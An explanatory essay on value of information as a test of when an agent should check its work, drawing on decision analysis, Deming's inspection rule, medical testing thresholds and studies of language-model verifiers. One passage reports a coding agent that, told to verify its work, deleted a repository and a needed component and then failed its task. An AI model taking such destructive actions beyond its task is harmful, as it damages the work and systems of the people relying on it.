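# Value of Information as the Test of When to Check One's Work

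## Errors, checks and costs

In decision theory, the value of information is how much learning something before a decision improves that decision. The idea belongs to decision analysis, a discipline that Ronald Howard of Stanford University named in 1966. It has since spread through medicine, the drug industry, and oil and gas, where a company may have to choose between committing a large sum now and paying for a test first. Deciding whether to check finished work is the same choice on a smaller scale. A check takes time, money or computation, and it provides only information, so any errors remain until somebody acts on the result.

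*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A coding agent (a language model that can run commands on a computer) had to write a search pattern to find dates in log files. It tested its pattern, saw nothing wrong and declared the task complete. A second model then tried a log line in which the date came before the IP address, and the pattern missed the date. The agent repaired the pattern and passed the final grading. In a comparison run without the second model, the agent ran its own tests, submitted and failed.

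An agent with a finished draft can submit it as it stands, revise it on the chance that something is wrong, or check it first and decide afterwards. A *check* here means any action that costs something and returns a signal about whether a piece of work is right, such as running a test or asking a reviewer. Revising is a separate action, since it changes the work and returns no signal. Choosing between the options takes three quantities:

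- The *error probability*, p, is the agent's probability, before the next check, that the work is wrong.
- The *loss*, L, is how much worse it is to deliver wrong work than right work.
- The *checking cost*, c, is everything the agent gives up to run one check, in the same units as the loss.

The probability p describes the agent's evidence. The draft is already either right or wrong, and two agents who know different things about it can reasonably hold different values of p.

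The standard way for an agent to compare its options is by expected value, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines expected utility the same way, where the value of an outcome measures how much the agent prefers it to the alternatives.

The running example uses the illustrative values L = 100, p = 0.2 and c = 4. If right work is worth 0 and wrong work is worth −100, submitting the draft has an expected value of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) = −20. Each submission loses either 100 or nothing, and 20 is the average loss over many drafts like this one.

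### Revising without checking

If one draft in five is wrong, whether revising all of them helps depends on two more numbers. The *repair rate*, q, is the probability that revising wrong work makes it right, and the *damage rate*, h, is the probability that revising right work makes it wrong. In the running example, q = 0.8 and h = 0.25, and we ignore the time and effort that revising takes.

Out of 100 drafts, 20 are wrong, and revision repairs 16 of them. But 80 are right, and revision spoils 20 of those. The agent started with 20 wrong drafts and ends with 24. Per draft, the gain from revising is

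L × [p × q − (1 − p) × h] = 100(0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.25) = −4.

So an agent that cannot check should submit. This is the default against which any check has to prove itself.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the break-even point for this kind of revision: q has to exceed h(1 − p)/p. With p = 0.2, the multiplier on h is 4, and 4 × 0.25 = 1, so in the running example even a reviser who repaired every error would only break even. When 95% of the work is already right, the multiplier is 19. At the example's repair and damage rates, revising beats submitting only when p exceeds 0.25/1.05, or about 0.24, which is slightly above the example's 0.2.

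The running example's repair and damage rates each have a close counterpart in real data, though the two come from different models. Reitich had two language models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, each solve 500 arithmetic problems alone and then again after reading the other's worked solution. Mistral repaired 263 of its 327 wrong answers (a repair rate of 0.80) and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones. Llama repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers and spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones (a damage rate of 0.27), so its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%.

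When models reconsider an answer with no new evidence, both rates seem to be lower. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* with 29 openly available models on three question sets. In six representative combinations of model and question set, repair rates ran from 21% to 48% and damage rates from 1% to 19%. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of all 82 combinations. The largest gain among the six came from Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where revision repaired 381 answers and damaged 44. Only 17% of the model's first answers were right, so there were far more answers to repair than to damage. At the same two rates (35% and 19%), revision would lower the accuracy of a model with 80% of its first answers right by about 8 percentage points. This assumes that the rates carry over to the better model, which they may well not.

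### Updating the error probability

An agent that revises blindly cannot tell wrong drafts from right ones. A check helps it do so, and the agent can then use Bayes' rule to compute the new error probability from the check's signal.

The rule is easiest to see in counts. Suppose a check flags 90% of wrong drafts and also, by mistake, 10% of right ones. Run it on 100 drafts from the running example:

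| | Check flags the draft | Check passes the draft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Right drafts | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

A flagged draft is one of the 26 in the first column. Of these, 18 are wrong, so the error probability rises from 0.2 to 18/26, or about 0.69. A draft that passes is one of the 74 in the second column, where only 2 are wrong, so its error probability falls to 2/74, or about 0.03. Since the threshold for revising is 0.24, the agent should revise after a flag but not after a pass.

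The general formula does the same thing with probabilities. Write d for the *detection rate* (the probability that the check flags work that is wrong) and f for the *false-alarm rate* (the probability that it flags work that is right). Then

p after a flag = p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × f],

p after a pass = p × (1 − d) / [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × (1 − f)].

The result becomes the p for whatever the agent decides next, including whether to check again.

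In the table, a flagged draft is 69% likely to be wrong, even though the check detects 90% of wrong drafts. That likelihood drops quickly as errors get rarer. If only 2% of drafts were wrong, the same check would flag 18 wrong drafts and 98 right ones in every thousand, and a flagged draft would be wrong about 16% of the time. *HALLMARK* (2026), which deals with language models that look for faulty citations, puts the cost of such a check at roughly a hundred times that of a simple rule-based tool. The expense is justified mainly where faulty citations are common, or where a person reviews the flags afterwards.

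### What a check costs

Computation is the easiest part of c to measure, because language models process text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and providers usually bill by the token. *Tokenomics* (Salim, Latendresse and colleagues, 2026) counted the tokens that ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed entirely by language-model agents, used on 30 programming tasks with GPT-5. Code review took 59.4% of the tokens on average, and the first writing of the code took 8.6%. Review in ChatDev includes rewriting, so checking alone took less than 59.4%. But about half of the review tokens were input, because the agents pass the code back and forth as they discuss it. The cost of a check like this therefore grows with the size of the work, however small the fault. The gap is smaller in *LoLBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on large software systems, where verification took 26.4% of the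 input tokens that the agents had to process afresh and editing took 19.8%.

Delay also does harm, and the harm rarely grows in proportion to the delay. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial on language models for electricity networks, proposes measuring the "time to verified answer", the total time spent on generation, tool use and verification over every round of the agent's work. A grid operator dispatching power needs the verified answer within a useful time window. Extra seconds may do almost no harm within that window, but the answer can lose all its value if it arrives even a second late.

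The other work that the agent could have done instead of checking also counts toward c. In one run that Zhang and colleagues describe, a reviewing model correctly confirmed that a program still failed to clean up after a cancelled task, but the agent hit its 45-minute limit before it finished a repair, so the check changed nothing. In another run, an agent instructed to verify its work deleted a repository to prepare for a further test, removed a necessary component along with it, and failed a task that it had passed without those instructions. Such damage also belongs in c, although it is easy to leave out because it isn't billed.

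All these items must be expressed in the units of the loss. In the running example, c = 4 and L = 100, so one check costs as much as 4 percentage points of error probability. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) makes the conversion explicit by scoring each checking method by its gain in accuracy minus λ times its cost, where λ is the user's willingness to pay. The user has to choose λ, because it can't be determined by measuring tokens or seconds.

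Ro and colleagues also measured the overhead of checking. They took single outputs from a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on question-answering, mathematics, coding and tool-use tasks, and applied one of several checking methods to each. The model criticised its own output, a much larger model criticised it, several models debated the answer, or a separate model judged between candidates. Using a single method on a single output took up to 28.9 times as long and cost up to 53.2 times as much as running the model without verification.

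Those figures are maxima, the one for time from instruction-following tasks and the one for cost from coding tasks. Some of the methods also rewrite the output, so the ratios include revision as well as checking. The baseline is a single answer from a small model, which is very cheap. If that answer costs a tenth of a cent, 53 times as much is about five cents, which is a lot to spend on a trivia answer but very little for preventing an error in a payment system.

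For longer pieces of work the ratio can be far smaller. Zhang and colleagues compared 17 ways of organising checks across seven coding models, and measured the cost of whole runs, including revisions. With review by a separate, low-priced model, runs cost 1.13 to 1.25 times the baseline on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and 1.00 to 1.04 times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Rejecting the agent's first attempt to finish and telling it to keep working cost more, at 1.48 to 1.76 times the baseline, and on average improved accuracy less than the separate review did. Whether checking is expensive therefore depends on the check and on how much the work itself cost.

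### Policies and rewards

The terms for describing how some agents learn when to check come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives numerical *rewards* and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more of them. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action given what it has seen so far, and the *optimal policy* is the one with the highest expected total reward. Zhang's self-correction experiments compare three simple policies: always keep the first answer, always revise it, or revise only when features of the first answer suggest that revision will help. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 80.8% of yes-or-no reading questions correctly under the first policy, 72.3% under the second and 86.0% under the third, selective policy, though Zhang treats the results for the selective policy as exploratory.

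An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is 1 if a verifier marks the final answer correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the resources used to produce the answer. A *process reward* scores steps along the way, which can be reasoning steps, tool calls or turns in a dialogue, according to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). Running a check is one such step, so a trainer can reward it directly, for example with a fixed bonus per check, but the bonus may not match the check's value.

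A single check is worth running when seeing its signal raises the expected value of the best decision by more than the check's cost, c. In the running example, the best decision without a check is to submit, which has an expected value of −20, so a check that costs 4 is worth running only if the decisions that follow it average better than −16.

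## What a check is worth

Suppose the agent can run a *perfect check*, which flags every wrong draft and passes every right one. Out of 100 drafts in the running example, it flags 20. The agent revises those, repairs 16 of them, and submits the other 80 as they are. Four drafts are still wrong, so the average value is −4 per draft. Without the check, the agent's best option is to submit everything, at an average of −20. The check therefore raises the average value by 16, or by 12 after subtracting 4 for running the check.

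The 16 is the *value of information*: the expected value of the best decision the agent can make after seeing the signal, minus the expected value of the best decision it can make without it. The 12 is the *net value* of the check, which is the value of information minus the checking cost. As a formula,

value of information = Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ E[value of a | s] − maxₐ E[value of a].

Here s is a signal the check can return, P(s) is its probability before the agent runs the check, and a is an action open to the agent. In the first term, the agent picks the best action for each signal, and the formula averages the results. In the second term, the agent has to pick one action for every case.

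In his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*, Ronald Howard asked how much a company bidding for a contract should pay a clairvoyant to reveal what the competition will bid. Raiffa and Schlaifer had already worked out the value of information for statistical problems, such as testing a few parts before accepting a whole delivery, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). They distinguished the expected value of perfect information, which reveals the truth, from the expected value of sample information, which is only evidence about the truth. Nearly all real checks provide sample information, so their value lies between zero and the value of a perfect check.

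The agent can count costs and losses in a unit other than money, as long as each unit matters as much as the next. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a clinic director deciding whether to adopt a new drug. The director can measure the benefit of the right choice in patients cured, and the cost of a longer trial by its effect on cures among the patients who take part.

It also helps to value each possible signal separately, as Raiffa and Schlaifer do. In the running example, a flag from the perfect check is worth 80, because the agent revises a wrong draft (worth −20 on average) instead of submitting it (−100). A pass is worth nothing, because the agent would have submitted the draft anyway. The average value is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 0 = 16, so the check is worth running even though it changes nothing four times out of five.

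The value of a perfect check is also the most the agent should spend on checking. Raiffa and Schlaifer prove that it equals the expected *opportunity loss* of acting at once, which is the average shortfall from the choice the agent would have made had it known the truth. In the running example, the shortfall is 80 on one draft in five, which again averages 16. No combination of checks on the original draft can be worth more than this if the agent submits after one revision. Committing in advance to four checks at 4 each could therefore at best break even.

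### How the value depends on the error probability

As long as submitting is the better choice without a check, the benefit of a perfect check comes from catching errors the agent can repair. Its value is therefore L × p × q, or 80p in the running example. This equals the check's cost of 4 when p = 0.05, so if fewer than one draft in twenty is wrong, even a perfect check isn't worth running.

The value of a check rises with p only up to the threshold for revising, which is about 0.238. Above that threshold, an agent without a check would revise every draft, so the check helps only by letting the agent leave right drafts alone. That is worth L × (1 − p) × h, or 25(1 − p), which falls to 4 at p = 0.84. Beyond that point, the agent should revise without checking.

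| Error probability p | Best choice without a check | Value of a perfect check | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Submit | 1.6 | −2.4 |
| 0.05 | Submit | 4 | 0 |
| 0.20 | Submit | 16 | 12 |
| 0.238 | Either | about 19 | about 15 |
| 0.50 | Revise | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.84 | Revise | 4 | 0 |
| 0.95 | Revise | 1.25 | −2.75 |

In both cases, a perfect check is worth L times the smaller of p × q and (1 − p) × h. This value is highest when submitting and revising look equally good to the agent, because the expected loss from choosing wrongly without a check is then greatest. In this example, a check that costs more than about 19 is never worth running, whatever the error probability.

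If revision never spoiled correct work, h would be 0 and, by this expression, even a perfect check would be worth nothing, because the agent could revise every draft without risk. This depends on the example's assumption that revising takes no time or effort. When revising does take time or effort, a check also saves the agent from revising drafts that don't need it.

### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal agent

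Leaving aside the resources it uses, a check cannot make the decision worse for an agent that updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected value. The proof is easiest to follow in the table below, where each cell is the probability of a signal multiplied by the expected value of an action after that signal, for the perfect check at p = 0.2.

| | Submit | Revise | Best cell in the row |
|---|---|---|---|
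| Flag (probability 0.2) | −20 | −4 | −4 |
| Pass (probability 0.8) | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Total | −20 | −24 | −4 |

The argument works for any number of signals and actions:

1. The cells in each column add up to the expected value of that action without the check. This follows from Bayes' rule, because the updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each signal is, average back to the original ones.
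2. An agent without the check has to pick one column and take its total. Here the best column is "Submit", at −20.
3. An agent that sees the signal can pick a different column in each row. In every row, the best cell is at least as high as the cell in the "Submit" column.
4. Adding up the rows, the best cells therefore total at least as much as the best single column.

The two totals are equal only if the same action is best, or tied for best, after every signal. Otherwise the informed agent does strictly better.

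I. J. Good published this proof in a three-page note in 1967. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. A horse has one probability of winning given its jockey, and another given the jockey and everything else you know. On the theory Ayer was attacking, both are correct. Good answered that acting on the fuller evidence has at least as high an expected value. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea further back. Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a note he never published, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson gave a related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954.

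Good also applied the result to evidence the agent already has. Consulting a record is an observation, so an agent should keep consulting its records as long as doing so takes practically no time or effort. For a coding agent, these records would include the output of tests it has already run.

The theorem covers only information, so it doesn't apply to a check that alters the work or uses up the time for repairs, or to an agent that misreads the signal. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz rejects the general conclusion and examines what the proof assumes. The theorem also assumes that checking uses no time, money, or other resources, so it gives no reason to run a check that does. It shows only that a check's value is never negative before the agent subtracts the value of the resources used.

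### Why a check cannot improve a fixed action

A check does not, on average, make submission safer. If the agent submits after both a flag and a pass, its expected value is still −20, as it was without the check (−20 + 0 in the "Submit" column). A flag raises the expected loss from submitting from 20 to 100, and a pass lowers it to 0. Weighted by their probabilities, these losses average 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20.

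The same holds for any action and any check that doesn't change the work. Averaging the action's expected loss after each signal, weighted by the probability of that signal, gives the original expected loss, because each possible state of the work is counted with its original probability. So a pass can lower the expected loss of an action only if a flag would raise it.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a planner that overlooks this can end up never verifying anything. The paper studies agents that store facts from earlier sessions and have to decide which ones to verify before acting. A natural approach is to score each verification by how much it lowers the expected loss of the planned action, minus its cost, and to verify only when the score is positive. By the argument above, the expected reduction is always zero, so each score is just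 minus the verification's cost and is never positive.

A check has value only if some possible result would change what the agent does. Each such result contributes its probability multiplied by the improvement from switching actions, and the sum of these contributions is the value of information. An agent can begin by asking what it would do after each possible result. If it would do the same thing every time, it can skip the check without estimating anything else.

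### Uncertainty, confidence and errors found

A check that removes more uncertainty can be worth less, so the amount of uncertainty removed is not a reliable guide to when to check. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A draft with p = 0.5 has one bit of uncertainty, the same as a fair coin toss, and a draft with p = 0.2 has about 0.72 bits. A perfect check removes all the uncertainty in both cases, but it is worth 12.5 on the first draft and 16 on the second.

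A check can remove a great deal of uncertainty and still be worth nothing. An agent about to post a parcel may have no idea whether the recipient's stored phone number is current. If the courier never uses the number, checking it would not change where the parcel goes or whether the agent sends it. Wang and colleagues call a stored fact *critical* only if an error in it would materially change the loss from the planned action, so a fact can be related to the task without being critical.

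A signal about the right question can also fail to change the decision. Suppose p = 0.02 and the check's most alarming possible result would raise it to 0.2. That is a tenfold increase, but 0.2 is still below the threshold of 0.238 for revising. The agent would submit whatever the result, so the check is worth nothing.

Low confidence is another poor guide to when to check, because it doesn't account for the size of the loss. Suppose an answer is 99.9% likely to be right, but the loss from an error is 100,000 instead of 100. At the running example's repair rate, a perfect check is worth 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.8 = 80, which is 20 times its cost. Now suppose another answer is only 50% likely to be right, but the loss is 10. The best choice without checking is to revise, and a perfect check is worth 10 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 1.25, less than a third of its cost. The agent should therefore check only the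 answer it is nearly sure of.

Wang and colleagues give a similar case. An agent has a shipping address that it stored sixty days ago with a recorded confidence of 0.72. If it is sending routine printed documents, it should use the address without checking it. If it is sending a valuable item, it should confirm the address first, and decline to ship if it can't. The stored address and confidence are the same in both cases, so no score computed from the memory alone could distinguish them.

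They also built a gate that chooses verifications by their value of information and tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools. The gate spent 38% less on verification than a policy of verifying everything, and the agents completed nearly as many tasks (73.9% against 74.6%). The rate of harm fell from 28% to 7%. But the gate let through only 44% of actions, compared with 63% under the other policy, so some of the reduction in harm probably came from blocking more actions rather than choosing better checks.

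The value of a check stops rising, however, once the stakes are high enough. In Wang and colleagues' setting, the agent can decline to act and take a fixed penalty. If the possible loss from acting is large enough, an agent without a check would decline. A perfect check spares it the penalty whenever the stored fact is true, so the check is worth (1 − p) times the penalty, however much larger the loss becomes. Blind revision sets the same kind of limit in the running example. In both cases, the agent has a safer alternative without the check, and the check can save at most the loss from taking that alternative. If the check can also be wrong, then at high enough stakes even a pass doesn't justify acting, and the agent should decline without checking.

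The share of errors that a check finds is a third unreliable guide to its worth, because the agent gains only from finding errors it can do something about. Suppose an agent knows its draft is wrong, cannot repair it, and has to deliver it anyway. Even a check that finds every error would be worth nothing. It would also be worth nothing at p = 0.2 if the repair rate were zero, because the agent would submit flagged and unflagged drafts alike.

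The repair rate matters a lot even in less extreme cases. Zhang found repair rates of 21% to 48% when models reconsidered their own answers. At those rates, a perfect check in the running example would be worth only 4.2 to 9.6, and at the lower end it would barely exceed its cost. A check that also shows where the fault lies could be worth more, since it may raise the repair rate.

Finding an error that the agent cannot repair can still be useful if the agent can do something else with the work. Suppose the repair rate is zero again, but the agent can withdraw the draft for a loss of 30. Without a check it would still submit, since an expected loss of 20 is better than a certain loss of 30. With a perfect check it would withdraw only the one draft in five that is wrong, for an average loss of 0.2 × 30 = 6. The check is now worth 20 − 6 = 14, and all of that value comes from the option to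 withdraw.

### Deming's inspection rule

Manufacturers make a similar decision about parts from a supplier. They can inspect each part, or send it straight to the production line and deal with any defects later. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), W. Edwards Deming, a specialist in quality management, gave a rule based on the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a defective one through. Manufacturers following the rule inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above this ratio, and none if it is below.

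SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets out the costs behind the rule. Let k₁ be the cost of inspecting one part, k₂ the cost of taking apart, repairing and retesting a finished product that contains a defective part, and k the cost of finding a replacement part. If p is the share of defective parts, the average cost per part is

k₁ + p × k with inspection,

p × (k₂ + k) without it.

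The company has to replace a defective part sooner or later, so p × k appears in both lines and cancels. Inspection is cheaper when p × k₂ > k₁, or p > k₁/k₂.

Deming's ratio is the break-even point for a perfect check when the repair rate q is 1. The checking cost c is k₁, and the loss L is k₂, the extra cost of discovering the defect late. The value of a perfect check, L × p × q, is then k₂ × p, which equals k₁ when p = k₁/k₂. In the running example, this ratio would put the break-even point at 4/100 = 0.04, but the correct figure is 0.05 because revision repairs only 80% of errors.

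Deming's rule also has no upper limit like the 0.84 in the running example. Replacing a part without inspecting it would be pointless, because the replacement comes from the same supply and is just as likely to be defective. Installing the part is therefore the best choice without inspection, however high the defect rate.

The derivation covers one kind of part at a time. It assumes that the company tests every finished product before it leaves, that a product fails the test if and only if the part is defective, and that good replacements are available. The cost formulas also assume that inspection is never wrong.

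Deming's own examples show that the rule can lead to opposite decisions. A television manufacturer paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit, and repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so the ratio was 0.01. Only 0.015% of the circuits were defective. Testing saved less than half a cent in repairs per circuit on average, so the company was losing almost 30 cents on each one, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 circuits. In a department store, inspecting a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the ratio was 0.0005. One transaction in a thousand contained a mistake, which was twice the ratio, so the store should have inspected all of them.

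The rule leads to inspecting either every part or none because it treats all parts as equally likely to be defective. If inspecting one part has a positive net value, so does inspecting the next. Inspecting a quarter of a delivery therefore yields about a quarter of the gain or loss from inspecting all of it. In *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, Baudin (2017) considers a supplier with 3 defective parts in its last million. A delivery of 1,000 parts has a 99.6% chance of containing no defects. Finding no defects in 260 inspected parts raises that chance to 99.7%, and finding none in 510 raises it to 99.8%.

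If the company can tell which parts are more likely to be defective, it should group parts by risk and apply the rule to each group separately. It also needs to know that the defect rate is stable, so SPC for Excel cautions that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough parts to confirm that the supplier's process hasn't changed. Those inspections can be worth their cost even when the individual parts are almost certainly fine, because a bad result would change what the company does with later deliveries.

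Baudin agrees with the rule's logic but points out that the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to assess. Much of that cost is damage to the company's reputation, and the cost grows the further the part travels before anybody notices. But a rough estimate is often enough, because the decision depends only on whether the defect rate is above or below the ratio. At the television manufacturer's defect rate, testing would have saved money only if a bad circuit cost more than $0.30/0.00015 = $2,000, which is 67 times the estimate. The department store had much less room for error, because it should have stopped inspecting if its mistakes cost less than $250 each instead of the estimated $500.

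## Checks that can be wrong

A real check misses some wrong drafts and flags some right ones. Its value depends on its detection rate, d, and false-alarm rate, f, as well as on the repair rate, q, and damage rate, h, of the revision that follows a flag.

Suppose the agent revises every draft that the check flags and submits the rest. Compared with submitting everything, this changes the outcome in two cases:

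- With probability p × d × q, the draft is wrong, the check flags it and revision repairs it. This saves L.
- With probability (1 − p) × f × h, the draft is right, the check flags it anyway and revision spoils it. This loses L.

The average gain per draft is therefore

L × [p × d × q − (1 − p) × f × h].

For a perfect check, d is 1 and f is 0, and the formula reduces to L × p × q, as before.

In the running example, 200 of every 1,000 drafts are wrong. A check with d = 0.7 and f = 0.1 flags 140 of them, and revision repairs 112. The check also flags 80 of the 800 right drafts, and revision spoils 20 of those. The agent then delivers 108 wrong drafts instead of 200, so the check is worth 9.2 per draft, compared with 16 for the perfect check. After subtracting the cost of 4, its net value is 5.2.

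Missed errors account for 4.8 of the 6.8 points lost, and spoiled drafts for the other 2. Even so, lowering the false-alarm rate f by ten percentage points would add 2 to the value, while raising the detection rate d by ten would add 1.6. Right drafts outnumber wrong ones by four to one here, so a change in f affects many more drafts than an equal change in d. Raising d would help more only when p is above 0.238, the threshold for revising without a check.

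### Ignoring a flag

When errors are rare, revising every flagged draft can introduce more errors than it fixes. At p = 0.02, a batch of 1,000 drafts contains 20 wrong ones, and revising the flagged drafts repairs about 11 of them. But the check also flags 98 correct drafts, and revision spoils about 25 of those. The agent would deliver about 33 wrong drafts instead of 20, even if the check used no resources.

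An agent that can ignore the flag avoids this loss by submitting everything, so the check is worth zero to it. Good's proof that free information cannot hurt also depends on the agent being able to choose the best action after each signal. A system that automatically revises whatever a checker flags doesn't have that choice, so a free check can harm it.

The agent should act on a flag only if p × d × q is greater than (1 − p) × f × h. The two are equal when

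p = f × h / (f × h + d × q) = 0.025/0.585,

or about 0.043. At that point, a flag raises the error probability to exactly 0.238. Below it, even a flagged draft is too likely to be right for revision to be worth the risk.

A similar limit applies to drafts that pass. When p is above 0.238 and the agent would otherwise revise everything, submitting the drafts that pass saves right ones from damage but leaves missed errors in place, for a gain of

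L × [(1 − p) × (1 − f) × h − p × (1 − d) × q].

The gain falls to zero at p = 0.484. Above that, the agent should revise even drafts that pass, so the check is again worth nothing.

| Error probability p | Value of the perfect check | Value of the noisy check | Net value of the noisy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.6 | 0 | −4 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.4 | −3.6 |
| 0.111 | 8.9 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 16 | 9.2 | 5.2 |
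| 0.238 | 19.0 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| 0.398 | 15.1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 12.5 | 0 | −4 |

At a cost of 4, the noisy check is worth running only when p is between about 0.111 and 0.398, compared with 0.05 to 0.84 for the perfect check. The noisy check's mistakes reduce its value by 43% at p = 0.2 and shrink the range in which it is worth running by 64%. An agent with a noisy check therefore has less room to misjudge p.

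### Testing thresholds in medicine

Doctors face the same decision when they suspect a disease. They can withhold treatment, treat at once, or order a test and act on the result. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two probabilities of disease that separate these choices. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the "testing" threshold, test between the two thresholds, and treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold.

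Treating a patient is like revising a draft, in that it helps when something is wrong and can do harm when nothing is. If tests were perfect and free, doctors would test everyone whose diagnosis was in doubt. If there were no test, they would need only one threshold, the probability of disease above which they treat. With an imperfect test they need two, as *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains for tuberculosis, where doctors often have to rely on such tests.

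For a test that poses no risk to the patient, Medical Algorithms' *testing and test treatment thresholds* gives a formula for the lower threshold. It has the same form as f × h / (f × h + d × q), with the risk of treatment in place of h and its benefit in place of q. Pauker and Kassirer also allow for the test's own risks, which play the part of the checking cost. Adding that cost to the running example gives

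lower threshold = (f × h + c/L) / (f × h + d × q) = 0.065/0.585 ≈ 0.111,

upper threshold = [(1 − f) × h − c/L] / [(1 − f) × h + (1 − d) × q] = 0.185/0.465 ≈ 0.398.

These formulas depend on the loss only through c/L. As L grows, c/L shrinks and the range widens, but it never extends beyond 0.043 to 0.484. Outside those limits, neither result of the check would change what the agent does, however large the loss. A large enough loss can justify a perfect check at any error probability other than 0 or 1.

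*The threshold model revisited* says the threshold model is probably one of the most important advances in medical decision-making, but that few clinicians use it at the bedside. One common explanation is that the model assumes doctors maximise expected utility, while real doctors often treat at probabilities above or below the ones it prescribes. These departures don't show whether doctors would do better by following the thresholds.

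### Two cut-offs on a cheap score

So far the agent has had one check and has used the same estimate of p for every draft. Many systems also have a check that uses few resources and scores each piece of work, and they can use that score to decide when to run a better check that uses more. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) work out the best way to do this in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*. Their first check, the weak verifier, gives each answer a score w between 0 and 1. The second, the strong verifier, determines whether the answer is right, and they assume that it makes no mistakes. Given the score, the system can accept the answer, reject it, or call the strong verifier and follow its result.

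The theorem assumes that the score is *calibrated*, which means that among answers with a score of 0.8, for example, 80% are right. Let one call to the strong verifier cost 1. In the same units, let A be the cost of accepting a wrong answer and R the cost of rejecting a right one. At score w, the expected costs are then

- A × (1 − w) for accepting,
- R × w for rejecting,
- 1 for calling the strong verifier.

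Accepting has a lower expected loss than calling the strong verifier when w is above 1 − 1/A, and rejecting does when w is below 1/R. So the best policy has two cut-offs. With A = 10 and R = 5, the system should accept answers that score above 0.9, reject those below 0.2, and verify everything in between. If the loss from mistakes is small enough compared with the loss from verification, the middle range disappears and the system never needs the strong verifier.

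The perfect check in the running example fits this pattern. If w is the probability that a draft is right, the agent should submit without checking when w is above 0.95, revise without checking when w is below 0.16, and run the check otherwise. These limits are equivalent to the earlier ones of 0.05 and 0.84, which were for the probability that the draft is wrong.

Since the best policy always takes the cheapest of the three options, its average cost is

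E[min{1, A × (1 − w), R × w}],

where the average runs over the scores that the weak verifier gives. Kiyani and colleagues use this formula to explain why calibration isn't enough. Suppose half of all answers are right, and a weak verifier gives every answer a score of 0.5. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but with A = 10 and R = 5 the system would have to call the strong verifier every time, at a cost of 1. Now suppose another weak verifier gives half the answers 0.95 and the other half 0.05, and is also calibrated. Accepting the high scorers costs 0.5 each and rejecting the low scorers costs 0.25 each, so the average cost falls to 0.375 without a single call. Kiyani and colleagues call this property *sharpness*: the scores are often close to 0 or 1.

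In practice, the scores may not be calibrated, and the right cut-offs may be unknown. Kiyani and colleagues built an algorithm that learns the cut-offs as it works. The user sets one target for the share of wrong answers accepted, say 15%, and another for the share of right answers rejected. With the 15% target, whenever the strong verifier finds a wrong answer, the algorithm raises the acceptance cut-off by 0.85 of a step if the answer scored above it, and lowers the cut-off by 0.15 of a step otherwise. These movements balance when 15% of wrong answers score above the cut-off.

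If the system accepted every high-scoring answer without calling the strong verifier, it could not detect that it was accepting too many wrong ones. The algorithm therefore sends a small random share of those answers to the strong verifier and gives the results extra weight to make up for their rarity. Kiyani and colleagues prove that both error rates stay close to their targets over a long run, whatever questions arrive and however poor the weak verifier is. With a poor weak verifier, the system has to call the strong one more often, which costs more money.

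The experiment tested the algorithm on small (4 × 4) Sudoku puzzles, which GPT-4o-mini filled in one digit at a time. DeepSeek-Chat scored each move, and a program that knew the solution was the strong verifier.

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Algorithm, 20% error targets | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Algorithm, 10% error targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
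| Algorithm, 3% error targets | 42.7% | 2.14 |
| Algorithm, 1% error targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Strong verifier on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |

The first 2.14 strong checks per puzzle raised the success rate by 9.1 percentage points. Going from 2.87 to 5.32 checks added only 1.1 points, so each of these later checks added about a tenth as much as an early one. Whether they are worth running depends on the value of a solved puzzle.

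On MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, the number of strong checks saved depended on how far the scores were from the midpoint of 0.5. On easy problems, the average distance was 0.467, close to the maximum of 0.5, and the algorithm came close to full accuracy with few strong checks. On the hardest problems, the average distance was 0.358, and the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, while verifying everything reached 63.5% with 2.8.

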